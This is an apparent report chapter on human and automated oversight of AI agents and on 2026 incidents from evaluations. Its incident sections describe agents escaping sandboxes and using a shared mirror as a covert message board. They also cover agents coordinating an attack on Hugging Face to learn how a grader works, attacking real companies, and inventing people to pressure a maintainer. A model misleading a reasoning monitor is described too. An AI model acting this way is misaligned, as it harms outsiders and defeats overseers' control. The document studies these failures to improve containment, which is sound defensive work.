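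A high approval rate can come from careful reviewers as well as careless ones. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of requests, and someone who clicks "allow" without looking approves 100 per cent. A high rate does mean that most interruptions changed nothing, which is a drawback in itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. Software should therefore not treat them as evidence that the user wants the same action approved automatically in future.

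Measuring reviewers' attention requires planting requests that a careful reviewer would refuse. Anthropic did this in a study where paid testers rejected 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner. Developers protecting their own files might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose.

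The same data show that an inattentive person adds little to an automated reviewer. Auto mode caught 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have caught 943.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of requests to perform a single action. A plan is easier to understand than a command, and changing course takes less effort before work has begun. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39 per cent does not measure how well they spot danger.

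### Vigilance and automation bias

Psychologists studied both parts of this problem long before coding agents existed. Vigilance declines when there is seldom anything to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an experiment in which people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

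Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid even when better evidence is available. *Automation*, Skitka's report on experiments for NASA, describes a test in which 80 students in a simple flight simulator had to respond to 100 events shown on gauges and a map. Half the students had an aid that announced the events, but it failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

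Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet they responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7. The aid improved average performance but made people worse at catching its failures, and the reason to put a person behind an automated monitor is to catch such failures.

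Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a useful product's would be, so these figures do not predict error rates in a clinic.

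In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed all the supplied checks. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would reveal little.

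Time spent was a better guide to whether participants found the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found it and 5.8 minutes on the others. A visible failure also made them more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These groups are small, but the pattern suggests that one bad incident may not keep reviewers alert for long.

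### Two-person rules in missile bases, banks and software

An obvious response to an unreliable reviewer is to add a second. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present, or to agree, before a sensitive action. The US armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. In Minuteman missile launch centres, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to operate both. A launch normally also needs a command from a second centre, in case both officers in the first act improperly.

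A two-person rule works only if people know when to apply it. In August 2007, US Air Force crews in Minot, North Dakota, mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews in succession omitted checks that would have revealed the warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody applied the special rules for nuclear weapons, because everyone believed the missiles were unarmed.

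Finance has a related practice called separation of duties, which divides a process so that nobody can complete it alone. The employee who enters a payment cannot approve it, and someone else compares the accounts with the bank's records. Barings Bank did not separate these duties in Singapore, where Nick Leeson controlled both the trading and the office that settled and recorded the trades. Leeson hid losses of more than £800 million, which ruined the bank in 1995.

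Many software teams require code review, and their code-hosting service blocks a change until someone other than its author approves it. A coding agent makes it harder to say who the author is. If a developer directs the agent and then approves its work, the service may record two accounts, but only one person has judged the change. The operator should count the developer as the author and require a colleague's approval. Using a second agent as the reviewer is a weaker substitute, since Ron and colleagues found that programs written by different models shared many errors.

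#### When the second check adds nothing

A second reviewer helps only if both people are competent to judge the action, judge it independently, and have the power to refuse it. Some of the few measurements of two-person checks come from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a medicine before giving it to a patient.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports on 298 nurses who were observed giving 5,140 doses to children in hospital. The nurses performed more than 90 per cent of the required double-checks, but only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent. Usually the first nurse told the second what to confirm. These checks were no better than a single nurse's check at reducing errors or their severity, and double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each. In *Understanding the informal aspects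 of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, one nurse said repeating the check seemed pointless because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that responsibility can diffuse between the two nurses, much like the shirking that Sagan described among guards. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. A new engineer may find it equally hard to refuse a request from the head of a software project, so the rules should let any reviewer stop a change without having to prove it is dangerous.

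Skitka also compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone in the flight simulator. The pairs made just as many errors of both kinds. The second member of each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, much like a colleague who approves requests between other tasks. Telling people to verify the aid's instructions, or showing the word "Verify" beside each one, did not help. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. However, Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

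Two weak reviewers can still miss most dangerous commands, even if their errors are independent. If each catches 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, together they catch about 25 per cent.

### The dispute over working alone in BSL-4 laboratories

In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. In 2008, the Justice Department named Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, as the sole culprit. Investigators cited the unusually long hours he had spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the attacks. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

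The accusation strengthened the case for requiring two people in a BSL-4 laboratory whenever anyone was working there. Locks, badges and sealed walls do not stop a researcher with legitimate access. Counting the tubes in a freezer also offers limited protection, because someone can remove a tiny amount of a microbe and grow more elsewhere. A camera may show a researcher moving liquid between tubes without showing which microbe it contains or whether the transfer is part of an approved experiment. If nobody examines the recording until later, it may help to identify a thief but will not prevent the theft. A trained colleague in the room is more likely to recognise that something is wrong and can challenge it immediately.

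*Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule* (LeDuc, Anderson and colleagues, 2009) reports that the directors of the major US BSL-4 laboratories opposed a general two-person rule. They pointed out that two or more people usually work near each other anyway, so the rule would matter mainly in the evenings, at weekends and when one person finished early. Someone would then have to enter or stay only to observe. The directors expected the observer's presence to cause time pressure, stress and distraction, which make mistakes more likely. They did support having two people for particular hazards, including work with monkeys and other animals, climbing ladders, moving heavy objects and supervising trainees.

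For other work, the directors preferred video to the two-person rule. They concluded that it was cheaper and better for both safety and security. Cameras in US BSL-4 laboratories could already follow a person through the rooms, and freezers usually recorded who opened them. Staff outside could watch and call for help without entering.

European laboratory experts only partly supported the US directors. Ippolito, Nisii and colleagues (2009), in *European Perspective of 2-Person Rule for Biosafety Level 4 Laboratories*, agreed that a risk assessment should decide whether a task needs two people. They accepted that video helps against unauthorised access and theft, but considered it of quite limited use for ensuring that staff handle pathogens properly, which the US directors had also claimed as an advantage.

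Neither article compares accident or theft rates under the two arrangements. The US directors cited more than 30 years without a clinical infection in their laboratories. That is good evidence about accidents but weak evidence about theft, which is rare and may leave no trace. The directors were also defending their own arrangements. Their safety argument is convincing for routine work by one experienced person. The security argument is stronger for a few acts, such as removing a sample from the freezer, where a second person would need to be present only briefly.

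An engineer who approves a change to a sandbox faces no physical danger, so the directors' main objection does not apply. Approval still causes delays and interruptions, which an operator can limit by requiring a second person for only a few kinds of change.

### Asking about fewer actions

The evidence on fatigue favours asking for approval less often, but people do not automatically pay more attention when they receive fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. One group reviewed every action individually and blocked 59.6 per cent of those that went beyond instructions. Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow",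 "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

Most of the difference came from "ask", the answer participants chose for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant later asked about an action beyond its instructions, they approved it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the group that reviewed every action individually. The comparison is imperfect because the rules group saw only actions they had marked "ask". "Never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered, so setting a firm limit in advance gave more protection than asking the same person later.

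*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a simulation in which each prompt made the next approval more likely. Reducing prompts helped only if the important ones remained. The simulation used an assumed rate of user fatigue, so operators cannot use its results to determine how many prompts are too many.

The remaining approval prompts are best used for irreversible actions and changes to the sandbox boundary. Auto mode's default block rules are a useful starting list. Anthropic groups them into destroying or leaking data, weakening security (for example, by disabling logs), acting on untrusted material, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. For important changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves.

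For the coding agent, the operator could let edits and tests run freely in the sandbox but require the developer's approval before the agent publishes a package or deletes shared data. Two engineers would have to approve a new entry on the network allowlist, a more powerful credential or a pause in monitoring. Each would read the request and record a decision before seeing the other's. Most of these changes can wait for a second engineer. One person should be able to shut down an agent alone, because a delay would increase the harm.

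### Showing what the action will do

Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically showing a command without its effect on the files. Even a short, familiar command can start a script containing any instructions.

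Sometimes the danger lies in steps taken before the agent requests approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

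Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval screen with 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about forbidden actions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
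| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of also stating the combined effect is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions and took twice as long as with the simplest one. An operator can spend that much time on each request only if requests are infrequent.

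The statement of effect should come from a log that the agent cannot change. Hossain and colleagues' monitor uses such a log, but it detected only 89.2 per cent of forbidden actions in a separate test. Reviewers should be able to open the underlying events, and the screen should mark any gaps in the record.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

A method used in airport security could help check whether reviewers are paying attention. Threat Image Projection software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage, then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. Screeners who perform poorly over a month must take further training.

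Planted cases may also help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to search for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the rare real targets when the researchers added extra ones and gave feedback on them. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Planting only obvious deletion commands might therefore do little to help reviewers notice a data leak. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over using a second reader (double screening).

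The operator of an AI sandbox can occasionally replace the text of a request with a dangerous one, as Anthropic did in its study. Only the displayed text changes, so approving it runs nothing harmful. These test requests should include data leaks and changes to the sandbox boundary as well as deletions, and some should come late in a long session. They should go through the normal approval process with the usual monitors running.

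A reviewer who refuses all 20 planted requests in a test could still have a true miss rate of up to 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A team would need about 300 planted requests without a miss to lower that limit to 1 per cent. If reviewers keep approving planted requests, reminders to be careful are unlikely to solve the problem, since Skitka's reminders had no effect. The operator should remove the access that makes the dangerous action possible.

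## How layered safeguards failed in the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had acted against real people or computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure everything the models could do. The agents reached the internet in a different way each time. OpenAI's agents broke through the barrier meant to keep them off it. In tests that another company ran for Anthropic, a misunderstanding had left the barrier open. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

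### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

In OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Each agent worked in its own container, with no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact agents in other runs. Agents could install software from the internal package mirror described earlier. The mirror was connected to the internet, and many workloads used it with one shared credential.

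The problems began during training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on documents it could not reach. It tried to get them through the mirror and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May, an agent in another training run left a note on the mirror asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the mirror became a message board. The shared credential allowed agents to write files, so they did not need to exploit a flaw to post notes. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

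On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the mirror. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice.

The agents' activity overloaded the mirror on 4 July. Staff investigating the outage discovered the administrator-level break-in. They took the mirror offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the functions that the agents had exploited. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

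This repair closed one route to administrator rights, but the mirror still connected the sandboxes to a machine with internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen it in late May and responders had identified it again on 27 June. Agents used the rebuilt mirror to reach the internet again early on 8 July, less than two days after it came online. By that evening they had a new message board.

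Resetting a sandbox doesn't change a model's weights, so rebuilding the mirror had erased the old messages but not what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the July activity while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. The company later found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so it went through the mirror instead. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to connected systems, and copied private data and code.

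Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. The discovery began with an alert that a security tool raised at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about unusual activity inside OpenAI. Staff began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors, and gained full control of a machine beneath the mirror. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, adopted in August, is aimed at such delays.

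### How many agents took part, and why

Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent took part.

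OpenAI had launched these runs as separate tests, so a safety estimate that treated them as independent would have been badly wrong. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an isolated agent would have had little reason to do.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, the group had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But the agents mistakenly believed, as described earlier, that the grader would check how they had obtained their answers, so they wanted to learn how it worked. They began the attack on Hugging Face to look for material that would show them, not to steal answers.

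The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. OpenAI agrees that the attack did not improve their scores, although its technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions than Wijk and colleagues do. Both accounts treat impossible tasks as a major cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

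None of OpenAI's safeguards is known to have ended the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

The figures for agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motives. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators caught several errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, agreed the questions with the investigators and could redact confidential information. The investigators state that, apart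 from the redactions marked in their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Which layers held

The environment had many safeguards, and several of them depended on the mirror.

| Layer | Purpose | Did it hold? | What it shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container around each run | Keep the agent's code away from the underlying machine | No; on 9 July two agents took over the virtual machine around it | Access to the same mirror as many other containers |
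| Block on direct connections | Keep the agent off the internet | Yes, but agents went round it | Relied on the mirror, which it let agents reach |
| Package mirror | Supply software without opening the internet | No, from 26 May | One service for many workloads |
| Mirror credential | Let agents download packages | No; agents used it to post messages and, on 26 June, to gain administrator rights | The same credential for many workloads until July |
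| Separation between runs | Keep agents from working together | No, from May | Relied on the mirror, where agents could leave messages |
| Web cache for some research workloads | Give controlled access to web pages | No; on 26 May agents used it to write to outside sites | One service for many workloads |
| Security monitoring | Alert staff to intrusions | Partly; alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Its sensor credentials were in the store that agents read on 19 July |
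| Staff response | Stop dangerous activity | Not on 27 June; partly on 5 and 6 July; yes on 19 and 20 July | Relied on warnings that did not reach the leaders in July |

OpenAI found no evidence that the misuse of the web cache in May was connected with the Hugging Face attack.

Counting layers can overstate how well a sandbox is protected. The block on direct connections worked when an agent tested it, but it added almost no protection because every sandbox was allowed to contact the mirror, which could reach the internet. A flaw in the mirror therefore defeated the mirror, the network block and the separation between runs together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

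OpenAI had a programme for monitoring models' reasoning, but it focused on internal coding agents and did not cover all research workloads. Research workloads also lacked the safeguards used around its commercial products, so the riskiest models ran with the fewest layers of protection.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in its research sandboxes to run in a microVM and at first refused all outgoing connections. It blocked access to the mirror and later removed the mirror from the sandboxes. In addition to the two layers of network isolation described earlier, new controls stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the design is meant to ensure that breaking into one workload or one supporting service does not by itself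 give access to the internet. In the July environment, a single break-in of this kind was enough to reach the internet.

The changes took time and computing power. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI paused training partly because of the incident, but also because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the critical level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

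Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). After the incident, OpenAI built a related test of how often agents try to compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary runs, the harness and instructions from its commercial products cut such attempts to less than 1 per cent of the rate under the simpler instructions it uses for research models.

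The harness and the instructions changed together, so the experiment does not show how much the instructions achieved alone. OpenAI does not report the underlying rates or the number of runs, and it attributes the harness to ChatGPT in one passage and to Codex in another. The July agents were also told to use only the named flaw, and they put enormous effort into getting around that instruction.

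Even a true hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. Applied to the 1,200 agents on the message board, it would have left 12, and a single agent was enough to start the board. Clear instructions take little effort to write and are worth including, but where agents can share what they find, the safeguards around them still have to withstand the few that ignore the instructions.

### The open connection at Anthropic's evaluation partner

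OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. All took place in environments built by Irregular, an outside company that tests models. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

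Claude had to find a flag by breaking into a fictional target, and in each incident it attacked real systems instead:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems, and it reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. It then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
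- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Calculating how often Claude attacks real systems when it can would require counting only the runs in which the connection was open, so six runs out of 141,006 is not that rate.

Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. No barrier broke in these cases, but nobody had verified that the connection was closed. The runs had no live monitoring, and later transcript reviews covered only a sample. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

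The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar of the US House of Representatives argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the three incidents. The fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August.

#### A monitor that believed the model

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. Anthropic (2026) later withdrew much of that defence, finding that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the internet was real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish their task.

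To test this, researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model gave up only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may also have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most repeated runs.

Anthropic also tested which of its safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The filters on a commercial model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A new monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, which concerned Anthropic most, because the model's explanations led it to classify the environment as a simulation. A monitor that relies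 on the agent's account of its situation will repeat any mistakes in that account. A record of outgoing connections would not have had this weakness.

#### One supplier, several laboratories

The same partner had built the environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* says that OpenAI reported a similar misconfiguration at Irregular, and quotes Irregular as saying that it has fixed the underlying problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* counts three laboratories with breaches involving a single vendor, and describes a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. An operator that checks its layers for shared causes of failure should therefore include its suppliers, because competing laboratories that look independent can rely on the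 same outside company's settings.

### Anthropic's rules for evaluators

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and resumed them once it had a set of practices for its partners to follow. It applies the same practices internally. The Anthropic post of 31 August lists them:

- **Isolation.** Tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the model, and the keys for it stay outside the sandbox.
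- **Checks beforehand.** The evaluator verifies this configuration before every evaluation. It also has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- **Solvable tasks.** The evaluator confirms that each task has a solution, because agents facing a broken task often look for other ways to complete it.
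- **Explicit scope.** The prompt states which targets, actions and networks are permitted.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run leaves the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Under the rule on scope, evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence becomes false if the barrier fails, and it then encourages the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The first still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network, so it is a separate, though weak, layer of protection.

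Anthropic's internal checks suggest that such mistakes are common. A search of recent tests in its own sandboxes found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none of this compromised outside systems. The search found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Anthropic has not yet published evidence on how well its partners follow the rules.

### AISI's tests with open internet access

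AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs of seven models on two simulated networks. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These numbers are a poor basis for comparing the models because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the change.

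No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems. None needed to, because the permitted connection already let them reach other people's systems. Agents also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts from earlier runs. Resetting every sandbox between runs would not have removed these messages and accounts, because they were on other people's servers.

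The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. There was no monitoring of the test itself, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data only on the morning of 28 July. Staff then responded quickly, ending all the runs and isolating the machines within an hour.

Much of the protection that worked came from outsiders. Besides the maintainer who refused, there was a member of the public who was suspicious of the malicious code and opened it only in an isolated environment. In Anthropic's test, the public registry's own security systems removed the package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases. An evaluator cannot count such defences among its own layers, because it does not control them and does not have their owners' agreement to test them.

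AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is also adding detailed network controls and live monitoring to its cybersecurity tests.

### Which extra layer would have helped

At OpenAI, the most useful addition would have been the filter recommended earlier for any package mirror. It runs on a separate machine and lets the mirror send traffic only to the package registries. Agents might still have relayed data through a permitted registry, so the filter would have narrowed this route but might not have closed it.

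Staff had reason to add such a filter at the time, because least privilege already called for one and they had seen forbidden internet access by late May. The June decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, because the responders had apparently not yet found the administrator-level break-in and nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate in an attack. But staff knew about the break-in by 5 July, so resuming the tests two days later, with the mirror still connected on both sides, was a mistake by ordinary security standards.

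A simple connection test would probably have been enough for Anthropic. Before each run, a program inside the sandbox tries to reach several outside addresses, and the run starts only if every attempt fails. High-containment laboratories test their seals for the same reason. An alarm on outgoing traffic would have been a good second layer. With most monitors, it is hard to separate a few harmful actions from many harmless ones, but in a test that should have no internet access, any outside connection except the one to the model is a fault. Neither measure would have required Anthropic to predict what Claude would do.

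AISI's case is harder because its agents needed some internet access. An allowlist would have kept them away from most of the internet, but a site that supplies tools may also let visitors open accounts and post messages. The agents needed permission to download but not to publish, and a monitor that could hold any attempt to contact a person. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. OpenAI had disclosed its incident only four days before the first unsanctioned action, so AISI had little time to learn from it. AISI could not have foreseen that an agent would invent people to deceive a maintainer, but it could have foreseen that a hacking test with open internet access might reach real targets.

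Checking that the tasks could be solved might have helped in all three cases. Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, some Claude agents could not reach their intended targets, and errors in some of AISI's prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Such a check removes one reason for an agent to look for a way out, but it cannot replace a barrier, because in some of AISI's runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still acted against outsiders.

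## Which safeguards carry over to AI systems

The connection test that Anthropic's evaluations lacked is much like the leak test that a high-containment laboratory must pass before it opens. Other laboratory safeguards are harder to copy. An autoclave kills everything in the waste, but an operator needs to keep at least some of what a coding agent produces.

Whether a safeguard carries over depends on whether its assumptions about what it contains hold for an AI system. A laboratory's HEPA filter, for example, traps at least 99.97 per cent of particles of the size that is hardest to catch. The remainder is usually tolerable, because a smaller dose is less likely to infect anyone and the particles reach the filter by chance. A network filter that stopped 99.97 per cent of an agent's attempts to send out a password would be much less useful, because about three in every 10,000 attempts would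 get through, and a single success would leak the password.

### Five differences between a microbe and an agent

Laboratory standards can permit a little leakage through a sealed wall because microbes do not search for weaknesses, but an AI agent can try one opening after another and learn from each failure. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports a test by the security company Trail of Bits. The tester had suspected that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber would defeat an ordinary virtual machine and, after seeing how often it did, concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills. Even a harmless-looking feature such as a display adds code that an agent can attack, which is an argument for the stripped-down microVMs described earlier.

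Agents also multiply differently from viruses. A virus needs hosts and days of incubation, which gives health officials time to trace contacts. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can start as many copies as their computers can run, and all the copies have the same blind spots. Copying also helps the operator, who, unlike a biologist, can save an agent's state and replay an accident under changed conditions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

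A laboratory mostly shares findings about a microbe and rarely needs to release the microbe itself. An AI agent is useful only through its outputs, so its operator has to release some of them and cannot make them all harmless first.

The fourth difference is the pace of change. Microbes mutate, so laboratories limit how many times they regrow a culture, but a strain that was dangerous in 1984 is dangerous today in much the same way. AI companies replace their models every few months, and connecting an old model to a new tool can immediately change what it can do.

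Finally, unlike viruses, agents follow instructions, including planted ones, so people can persuade them to leave containment or to stay in it. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who planted instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1 per cent of single attempts, but in 5 to 6 per cent of cases when they could adapt their attack over 100 attempts. Because agents follow instructions, an operator can also tell them where the boundary is.

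### Seven borrowed safeguards

Most safeguards carry over in part. The table separates the parts.

| Safeguard | Transfers | Transfers with changes | Does not transfer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | Separate machines and networks for the riskiest work | Check data and drives on the way out as well as in | Counting on distance to weaken a leak | A copied file loses nothing on the way |
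| Graded levels | Stricter precautions for riskier work | Reassess every model version and every new tool | One lasting grade for each named hazard | Abilities change, and tests may miss some |
| Airlock-style transfer | A holding area between inside and outside | Examine the contents on a machine the agent cannot reach | Treating a clean exterior as sufficient | An ordinary file can contain harmful commands |
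| Waste treatment | Wiping the environment after a run | Cutting outputs down to a narrow format | Sterilising everything that leaves | The output is the reason for running the agent |
| Commissioning tests | Testing before first use and after changes | Test before every run, and have a capable model look for gaps | A yearly interval | Settings change often, and an agent may find the gap first |
| Two-person rule | Two people for changes to the boundary | Each decides separately, using a log the agent cannot alter | A colleague watching every action | Agents act too fast and too often |
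| Incident reporting | Compulsory reports, including near misses | Warn suppliers and other AI companies within days | Waiting for symptoms to reveal a leak | A stolen password makes nobody ill |

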